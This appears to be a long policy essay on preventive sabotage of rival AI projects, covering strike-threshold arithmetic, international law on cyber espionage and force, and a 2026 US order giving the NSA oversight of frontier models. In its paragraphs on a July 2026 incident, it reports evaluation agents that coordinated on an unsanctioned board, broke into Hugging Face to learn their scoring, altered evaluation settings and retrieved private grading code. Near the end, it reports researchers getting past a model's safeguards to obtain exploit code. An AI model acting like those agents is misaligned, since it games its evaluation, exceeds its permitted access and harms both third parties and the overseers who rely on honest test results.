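A government may also retaliate for an attack that never happened. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. AI played an indirect part because organizations were hurrying to patch flaws it had found, and hasty patches can cause breakdowns. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching.

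A country preparing for war might well choose the same targets. In an ordinary week, officials could wait for engineers to find the cause of the failures. During a blockade of Taiwan, they might have had to decide within hours whether the failures were the first attack of a war, while the NSA, which would normally help answer that question, was dealing with its own outage. Patching makes networks safer, but it can also cause failures that defenders could mistake for an attack.

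James Fearon also points out, in his chapter of the same collection, that when a military system fails, its owner may be unable to tell whether an enemy exploited a weakness or the system simply broke. He thinks this could mildly favor peace if it affects both sides equally, since leaders who don't trust their own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation. But that hesitation would do little to protect an AI project from covert sabotage, which can take few resources to attempt and depends on few of the attacker's military systems working.

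Some intrusions are real attacks that no government ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. On July 19, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

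If those agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to computers run by a leading American AI company. The true explanation, that hundreds of programs had done it to find out how they were being graded, would have sounded like a poor excuse. METR did not publish its findings until the following month, and a government in a crisis might not wait that long. The July 19 commands would also have been confusing, because investigators would expect changed settings and stolen code from a foreign spy or a disloyal employee.

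RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a much larger event of this kind. Players acted as the American president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to establish was who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. RAND ran the scenario four times, which is too few to show how often officials would blame the wrong party. Since the players advised only the American president, the exercise also can't show how China would respond to a mistaken accusation.

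### When a strike seems worth the risk

A government that sees a threatening project has to decide whether to attack it before the evidence is complete. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to dominate, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of striking. If a strike is sure to work, a government that goes by expected value will strike when

*pL* > *C*

which is the same as *L* > *C*/*p*. In the earlier example of an agency watching 1,000 projects, a flagged project had a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous means about to give its owner dominance, *L* has to be only about seven times *C* to justify striking a project that is probably harmless.

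Different intelligence about the same projects changes the threshold:

| What the agency knows about a project | *p* | A strike seems worthwhile if *L* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources flag it | 57% | 1.8 times *C* |
| One source flags it | 14% | 7 times *C* |
| One source flags it and another does not | 3.5% | 29 times *C* |
| No source has checked it | 2% | 50 times *C* |
| The only source does not flag it | 0.45% | 220 times *C* |

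For moderate losses, good intelligence can prevent a mistaken attack. If *L* is ten times *C*, a government with one alarming report should usually wait for a second source. Striking at once means a loss of *C*, while waiting means an average loss of about half that if the rival can't finish in the meantime. Waiting is better unless a dangerous project has more than about a 50 percent chance of succeeding before the second report arrives.

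But a government that believes its national survival is at stake may put *L* at hundreds of times *C*. Above 29 times, the government would attack even after a reassuring second report. Above 50, it would strike projects it knew nothing about, and above 220, even those its agency had checked and found harmless. Better intelligence can't restrain a government that would attack whatever its spies reported. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned this way in November 2001, when he said that the United States had to respond to even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

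The mistake in this reasoning is to treat *C* as small and fixed. A strike on a nuclear power might start a nuclear war, which could also destroy the country that struck first. Suppose the strike has a chance *q* of stopping the project and a chance *r* of causing a war as bad as being dominated. The government should then strike only if

*qpL* > *C* + *rL*

When *L* is enormous, *C* hardly matters and the condition becomes *r* < *qp*. The size of the loss does not affect the decision, because survival is at stake whether or not the government attacks. If *p* is 14 percent and the strike has an even chance of working (*q*), the government should attack only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war (*r*) is below 7 percent. It would need to be confident of that during a crisis, and it might have to take the same risk again if the rival rebuilt.

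This makes open attacks on a superpower look unattractive even to a frightened government. It offers less reassurance about covert sabotage, because leaders may persuade themselves that *r* is close to zero. They will tend to underestimate *r* if they consider only how the rival would respond to the first attack and forget that they might have to escalate if that attack failed.

### Beliefs about winning

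The belief that the first state to reach superintelligence wins everything raises *L*, but it also makes each route to war more dangerous. Retaliation in kind looks useless to the leader, because its project is worth far more to it than the follower's is to the follower. An unexplained failure looks more suspicious, because a rival would have had a strong reason to cause it. States have less time to check a report, and the belief can justify threatening a rival's whole economy over a single data center.

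RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. MAIM's proponents worry mostly about the follower attacking the leader, but a leader with AGI might have better weapons and a short time to use them. The later *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 430* (2025), finds that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds are especially high if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first.

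Players in another exercise in the Infinite Potential series behaved much as this would predict. RAND asked them to consider what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on how much the first mover would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were more willing to act against China's progress. The players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead would last, which is probably harder than learning that a rival has one.

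Leaders who want to avoid war may fail to make that clear to a rival. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If a rival can misread restraint in a conventional crisis, it can certainly misread a limited attack on a data center, because such an attack is at least part of what it fears.

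### Whether superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence

Fearon thinks the feared loss is overstated. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together, so even a very intelligent system couldn't reliably estimate the chance of success. A rival could counter a missile shield with decoys and hypersonic missiles, or avoid it by smuggling a bomb into a port. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that missile defenses couldn't stop.

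Explosive growth also would not necessarily let a state conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, a danger the superpowers might cooperate to limit.

If Fearon is right, 14 percent is too high a value for *p*, because a dangerous project might succeed without giving its owner dominance. If only one in five successful projects would give dominance, *p* falls below 3 percent and *L* has to be about 36 times *C*. His argument about disarming strikes is persuasive, especially the point that nobody could rehearse one. But some of his countermeasures are alarming. He suggests that a state worried about its missiles could hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory, and finding one would cause a far worse crisis than finding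 a hacker. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis.

A correct argument also has to convince the people making the decision. Mueller stresses that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do.

### Blaming the race or the threat

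Iskander Rehman, Mueller and their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 commentary. Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He objects to the poor intelligence and the lack of a clear red line, and argues that the threat is not credible because neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

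The point about hundreds of targets is weaker than the others, because MAIM requires a state to disrupt only the threatening project, mostly by means short of bombing. The incentive to hurry is a more serious problem. A deterrent is supposed to slow a rival down, but a rival that can escape it by finishing first may speed up instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself is the danger, and a formal model partly supports them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the race as a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium both sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. But when Root adds shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control,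 cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible. The pressure to sabotage therefore depends on how much each side thinks it could lose even if it wins the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a clear escalation ladder would reveal a rival's intentions. If a rival kept hardening its project and refusing to negotiate after several rounds of sabotage, they think others would have ample confirmation that it was belligerent. That inference could start the war it is meant to prevent, because the saboteur would be treating a normal reaction to sabotage as proof that the sabotage was justified. A company with a harmless project would also improve its defenses after an attack, and its government would hardly want to open the site to its attackers.

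Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would keep military threats as a last resort but tie them to agreed safety and security standards. A government that attacked would then be responding to a violation of a known rule, whereas preemptive strikes arise partly because there is no rule. An attack would still be dangerous, but it would be easier for the target to know how to avoid one and for other countries to judge whether it was justified.

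### Resilience and restraint

RAND researchers have proposed strategies meant to make attacks less tempting without threatening to attack anyone. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

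In the strike calculation, a tougher AI industry lowers *q*, the chance that a Chinese attack would work. Defenses against new weapons lower America's own *L*, so it has less reason to attack because it expects to survive a rival's success. This second effect is the better answer to MAIM because it requires neither trust between the two sides nor exact knowledge of the rival's progress.

Resilience is expensive, though, and Mueller points out that a state pays for it in advance, while an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and may resist the loss of efficiency. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive one over time, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept that loss.

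Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would coordinate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also collect better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important measure would be broad preparation for AI-related disasters, from stronger cybersecurity to practice in running essential services during a breakdown. Mazarr compares this resilience to a secure second strike, because a rival has little to gain from attacking a country that can still retaliate.

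A promise not to attack is easy to break in the crisis it was made for, and Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He grants that a sudden threshold would change his analysis. His assumption is most likely to fail in an intelligence recursion. Better spying may also bring back some of the danger, since spying inside a laboratory can look like preparation for an attack.

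Neither national resilience nor a pledge not to interfere would stop a reckless developer. If a foreign company were about to lose control of a superintelligent system, resilient American power plants might not help much, and the pledge would be hard to defend. Mazarr wants national resilience to include work on keeping AI under control, but that work can't make a foreign laboratory safe unless the laboratory uses it.

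Diplomacy offers a little support for restraint. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House doubts that states can rebuild the old system of treaties. It considers agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons more feasible than agreements on either alone. AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

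The two approaches conflict most directly over what governments should believe. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to do so. MAIM depends on officials taking that potential seriously. Officials who play down superintelligence to calm Beijing may weaken the case for controlling it, but warnings strong enough to justify sabotage give Beijing a reason to strike first.

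## International law on spying and sabotage

International law leaves spying largely unregulated, limits sabotage, and forbids bombing a rival's AI project in nearly all circumstances. A hypothetical case shows where the rules are unclear. Suppose Chinese military hackers, working from China, break into the network of a private American AI company. They copy its research plans, then spend two months altering its training software, ruining a model that cost $1 billion to train. The chips still work and nobody is hurt. The same rules would apply if Americans did this to a Chinese company.

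### Spying

No general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime. Countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, but convicting a spy doesn't show that the government behind the spy broke international law. Some lawyers infer that espionage is lawful from the lack of a ban and how much states spy. Others think it breaks the general rule against exercising state power on another state's territory. A middle view is that international law doesn't regulate spying as such but may forbid particular methods.

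The Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known guide to the law on hacking, takes roughly the middle view. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, brought together the experts who wrote it. More than fifty states reviewed drafts, but the manual is not legally binding. Jensen (2018), one of the experts, describes their disagreements in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Most thought that copying data from abroad broke no rule, though a few thought that a severe enough theft might. But most thought that a spy who enters a country and plugs a USB drive into a government computer violates that country's sovereignty, its exclusive right to exercise state power on its territory. An agency that sends an officer into a data center is therefore on weaker legal ground than one that hacks in from abroad, even if both get the same files.

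Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that hacking from abroad also violates sovereignty, because the servers are on the victim's territory. He points out that American officials called the Chinese balloon of 2023 a clear violation of international law, though it had damaged nothing. The African Union, speaking for 55 states, took the same view of hacking in 2024. But the balloon is weak evidence about hacking because, as Jensen notes, states apply sovereignty differently in different places. A foreign aircraft needs permission to cross a border, while a satellite may pass overhead taking pictures. It is also hard to infer a right to spy from the fact that states spy, because they usually deny doing so. Terry cites a study that found no accused state claiming a right to violate another's sovereignty.

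China has published one of the strictest positions, which holds that no state shall use information technology for espionage and that breaking into another country's networks can violate sovereignty. France, according to the CCDCOE, counts any unauthorized penetration of its systems as a breach. The United States and Canada don't think that remote activity is unlawful in itself, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule. By China's standard, the hackers in the example broke the law when they entered the network, so China would have trouble defending the theft of the research plans. The United States would have trouble calling that theft unlawful, because by its standard the hackers may have broken no rule until they changed the software.

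An AI company could do little itself if a state stole its trade secrets. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* finds no general ban on stealing trade secrets for a state, and no clear answer on whether a victim could sue the spying government.

### Sabotage without physical damage

The case against the hackers gets stronger once they alter the training software. The Tallinn experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, and that disabling equipment sometimes does too. They couldn't agree about altering or deleting data on equipment that keeps working, which is what happened to the company. Canada considers whether an operation had significant harmful effects, and losing a billion-dollar model would probably count as one.

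A separate rule forbids intervention, which means coercing a state on a matter it is entitled to decide for itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Jensen and Gary Corn, formerly the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They think the answer depends largely on the intended result. Corrupting data to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China might be coercion, but a carefully designed operation might not break any rule. They say they are not recommending one.

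This distinction is a problem for MAIM because sabotage deters better when it is meant as a warning, but is then harder to defend in law. If the hackers only want to delay the model, and hope the company will blame its own engineers, they aren't demanding any decision from the American government. But trying to make the government give up superintelligence means trying to force a choice of national policy, which looks much more like banned intervention.

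The United States could hold China responsible only if it could attribute the operation to the Chinese state. China would be responsible for its own military hackers even if they exceeded their orders. It would be responsible for private hackers only if it had effective control over them or later adopted their work as its own. Jensen reads the effective control test so strictly that a government could supply the tools, choose the target and set the date without being responsible. Governments planning sabotage therefore have a legal reason to use contractors, which would make it harder for the victim to tell a crime from a state operation.

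The same gap applies to attacks by a company's AI agents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the target were a Chinese laboratory, such an attack would not count as an act of the United States unless the government had directed it. But most of the Tallinn rules on sovereignty are paired with a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take feasible steps to stop serious harm to another state once it knows the harm is coming from its territory. The Tallinn experts did not think that states had to monitor their networks for it.

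### When sabotage becomes force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. CCDCOE's *Use of force* shows that most governments with a published position compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of ordinary weapons to judge whether it is a use of force. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway so that trains collide. If hackers turned off a data center's cooling and ruined thousands of chips, many governments could call that force, because the damage would be physical.

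It is less clear whether sabotage that only makes a model useless counts as a use of force. American statements focus on injury and physical damage. France may treat an operation without physical effects as a use of force, depending on who carried it out, how deeply they penetrated and what they were targeting. The Netherlands doesn't rule out including an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact, and Norway mentions digital sabotage of power grids and banks. Ruining one company's training run probably wouldn't qualify under any of these positions, since the country's essential services would keep working.

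A government that saw the model as vital to national security could still argue that an operation against it was a use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* describes criteria proposed by Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's editor, under which an operation looks more like force the more it affects critical national interests. An American government that had called AI a race for survival could cite its own speeches as evidence that such interests were at stake.

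States have so far been reluctant to accuse one another of breaking the ban on force through a cyberattack. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was generally thought to have made such an accusation. Many lawyers believe that Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges, broke the ban, but Corn and Jensen know of no state that has said so. China officially urges prudence in applying the law of war to hacking, to keep conflicts from escalating (CCDCOE, *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*).

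Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself with force "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States has long disagreed and claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force. A missile that destroyed a large data center would probably be an armed attack on either view. But if Chinese hackers ruined some chips, the United States might think it could lawfully reply with force, and China might see that reply as the first illegal attack.

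### Countermeasures and necessity

If China admitted the sabotage, it could defend it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. That defense fails if building a powerful model breaks no law. A private company is also not a proper target for countermeasures unless its conduct is attributable to a state.

The United States would have a better claim to take countermeasures. It could block payments it owed to China or disrupt a Chinese model, because it wouldn't have to respond to hacking in kind. Its response would have to be proportionate, fall short of force and be reversible as far as possible. It would normally have to warn China, unless a warning would make the response useless. Most of the Tallinn experts thought an unharmed ally could not take countermeasures on the United States' behalf.

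China could make a more promising argument from the duty to prevent harm to other countries. If the US government knowingly let a company begin a reckless intelligence recursion, China could treat that failure as the breach and sabotage as the countermeasure. The weakness of this argument is that the harm hasn't happened yet. Environmental law requires states to take care that dangerous projects don't cause serious damage across a border, but its application to AI research is untested. If a treaty banned recursion, starting one would be a breach, and MAIM's lower rungs would be much easier to justify.

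Necessity is a different defense, which doesn't require the other side to have done anything wrong. A state may plead it when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This fits the danger of losing control of AI fairly well, since an uncontrolled system could harm China as much as the United States. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable.

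But the court rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. A spy agency that put the chance of a dangerous project at 14 percent, as in the earlier example, would be far from certain. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped create the situation, and a government racing to build superintelligence itself has arguably done that.

### Self-defense before an attack

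A state that launched a missile strike on an AI project would have to justify it as self-defense, even though the project had not yet attacked anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to act first. Australia, Israel and the United States are among the states that accept a right to act against an imminent attack. The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over an American steamboat, the *Caroline*.

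In December 1837 an American boat, the Caroline, was carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River at night, set the boat on fire and sent it drifting toward the falls. An American was killed. Britain claimed self-defense. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its response was reasonable and no greater than that need required. A government that has watched a data center for months and debated whether to bomb it will find this test very hard to meet.

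The Security Council considered a similar problem after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that it had acted in self-defense to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. On June 19 the council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to redress. It called on Israel not to carry out or threaten further attacks, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted in favor, though its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

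Resolution 487 is a strong precedent against bombing a project because of what it may later produce. It is a somewhat weaker precedent for a secret AI project, because Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors visited Osirak. When Israel destroyed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested and the Security Council did nothing. That silence doesn't make such an attack lawful, but a state that hides a dangerous project may get less help from other governments after an attack.

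The Bush administration argued in 2002 that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to weapons of mass destruction. A UN panel said in 2004 that a state could strike first if an attack was imminent, but had to take a more distant threat to the Security Council. Under that rule, a state that saw a more distant threat in another country's AI development would have to go to the Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

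Governments disagreed about the strikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that the American strikes had no legal basis, though he shared their aim. The BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, called the attacks on Iran a violation of international law. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany praised Israel for doing "the dirty work" for everyone. Some defenders of the strikes argued that Israel didn't have to show that a new attack was imminent, because it was already in an armed conflict with Iran after the two exchanged missile attacks in 2024. That argument would not help China or the United States justify an attack on the other, because they are at peace.

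After the attacks resumed in 2026, the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* accused Washington of treating the ban on force as optional. Repeated strikes could eventually change the law if other states accepted them as lawful. The objections of 2025 suggest this has not happened.

### Whether a bid for superintelligence is an act of war

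Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". This is arguable as a political judgment, but calling something an act of war doesn't create a right to use force under the UN Charter. The right of self-defence requires an armed attack or, on the wider view, an imminent one, and research is neither. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting how heavily a state may arm itself, except for limits the state has accepted. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development amounts to an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. But they were considering AI research in general, so their judgment is less decisive about a project close to superintelligence.

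A better case for Hendrycks and Khoja comes from the Tallinn Manual. Most of its experts thought a state could strike first if its enemy was clearly committed to attacking and waiting would lose the last chance to mount an effective defense. A rival of a superintelligence project could argue convincingly that it meets the second condition, because resistance might be hopeless once the project succeeded. It would also have to show that the other government had decided to attack, not merely that it soon could. The argument would be much stronger if that government had announced that it wanted superintelligence to disarm its rivals.

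Supporters could also cite the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. But the judges were discussing a state already acting in self-defense, and they did not hold that fear for its survival gives a state the right to attack.

International law sometimes follows what states do and accept, so the change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja expect could eventually produce a new rule. But that rule would apply to every state. If a bid for superintelligence justified force, China could lawfully bomb American data centers, which few American officials would endorse.

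### Threatening sabotage

Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. A government can defend nuclear deterrence by saying that it would use its weapons only after an attack, but the upper rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder involve threatening to strike first. If bombing a data center to stop an intelligence recursion would be illegal, threatening to do so is probably illegal too.

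Most states wouldn't regard spying on a company or corrupting its training run as force, so they wouldn't treat a threat to do either as a threat of force. Such a threat could still be part of an unlawful attempt to coerce another government. The legal problem grows as the threatened action gets closer to physical damage.

A simple warning can break the rule against threatening force. In June 2000 Surinamese gunboats ordered an oil rig working for a Canadian company to leave waters that both Guyana and Suriname claimed, and warned of consequences if it stayed. An arbitration tribunal decided in 2007 that this was an unlawful threat of force, although nobody had fired a shot. Japan's published position similarly describes a threat as a state indicating that it will use force unless another state accepts its demands. Finland says a threatened cyberattack could also break the rule if the threat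 is precise enough and directed at another state.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings of this kind. A government could lower its legal risk by warning that it would regard a recursion as a grave danger and respond as the Charter allows, but its rival would then know less about where the red line was. In practice, governments often threaten force without legal penalty. American presidents, for example, have said for years that all options were on the table with Iran.

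Consent would remove most of the legal difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches" that would let states disable AI projects together. If the United States and China agreed in advance on when either could use such a switch, using it within those terms would be neither unlawful force nor a violation of sovereignty.

### Data centers in wartime

Once an armed conflict begins, another body of law limits what each side may attack, regardless of who started the fighting. Its application to data centers was hypothetical until March 1, 2026, when drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said the centers supported American military and intelligence networks. American and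 Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers on March 5, according to Lawfare. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, reports that by October there had also been attacks on data centers in Russia and Ukraine.

An attacker may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Attacking any other building is unlawful even if it would harm few civilians, as Just Security explains.

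A shared data center can lose its protection because of one customer. The Intercept (2026) quotes the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz as saying that, under the dominant view, the entire building can become a military objective. SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, says data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets.

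A data center that only trains a commercial model is not a military objective just because an army might someday find the model useful. Good evidence that the army had ordered the model could change that, because the legal definition of a military objective includes an object's "purpose", which covers intended future use. Unlike most countries, the United States claims a right to attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports. An enemy could use the same reasoning to justify attacking American AI companies.

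Even when a data center is a lawful target, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker would have to consider people nearby as well as hospitals and banks that depend on the servers. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine how much danger civilians face. Hendrycks's advice to build in remote places is consistent with this. Placing likely targets near civilians, the tactic Mueller mentions, would conflict with the defender's duty to keep military objectives away from populated areas where it can. Employees are also civilians, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* notes that they lose their protection only if they participate directly in hostilities.

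If the Chinese hackers ruined the American training run during a war, these limits would apply fully only if the operation counted as an "attack", which the law defines as an act of violence. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) sets out four positions that have some support among states and experts. They lead to different results for the ruined run:

| An operation is an attack if it | Would ruining the training run count? |
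|---|---|
| Injures people or damages objects | No |
| Makes a system fail so badly that someone must replace parts | No |
| Disables a system without damaging it | Probably not, since the computers still work |
| Corrupts or destroys data | Probably |

Ukraine recently endorsed a combination of the first two. On that view, the rules that protect a civilian AI company from a missile attack would not prohibit a wartime enemy from ruining its model.

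## Intelligence agencies as overseers of AI companies at home

A government that threatens to sabotage foreign AI projects gives other governments a reason to threaten its own companies. If China warned that an American laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion, the president would have to find out quickly whether the warning was true. If it was, he would need a way to stop the laboratory before China attacked it. If it wasn't, he would need evidence that Chinese officials might believe. He would face similar demands if American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

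Until 2026, the US government learned about unreleased American models mainly through CAISI, the civilian testing center in the Commerce Department. The center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, took over the leading role.

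### The order of June 2, 2026

In May, President Trump nearly signed a stricter order that asked developers for access to their models 90 days before release. He rejected that draft hours before the planned ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

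The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the system. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to develop a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. They also had to settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models early.

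| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring hacking ability with the classified benchmark | The agencies | No |
| Designating a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | No |
| Asking whether an unfinished model would be covered | The developer | Yes |
| Giving the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing the "trusted partners" who get the model next | The developer and the government together | Yes |

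The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the government may see it well before the public does. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", which means a company may never learn how its model scored.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can decline the program but not the label. That is true, but the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. If a developer refused access, the agency would have to wait for the release or spy on the company. The order also rules out using this section to require licensing or preclearance. Like most executive orders, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a designation.

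The order leaves a large gap in restraining superintelligence projects because it measures hacking ability and applies to models that developers plan to release. A company could begin an intelligence recursion with a model kept for its own research, and the order would not require it to tell anyone. The NSA might still get some warning, since AI abilities tend to advance together and a model good enough to automate AI research would probably also be good at hacking. But a hacking score doesn't show how much of a company's research its AI systems are running.

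The order doesn't mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. CAISI has kept working on particular models, but by November its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the data company Scale made with CAISI and published in October. But outsiders had used CAISI's own publications, such as its evaluations of DeepSeek, to check what developers said about their models, and the NSA is unlikely to publish replacements.

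### Fable 5 and the export controls

The government showed that it could stop a release without the voluntary framework. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

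Officials were worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

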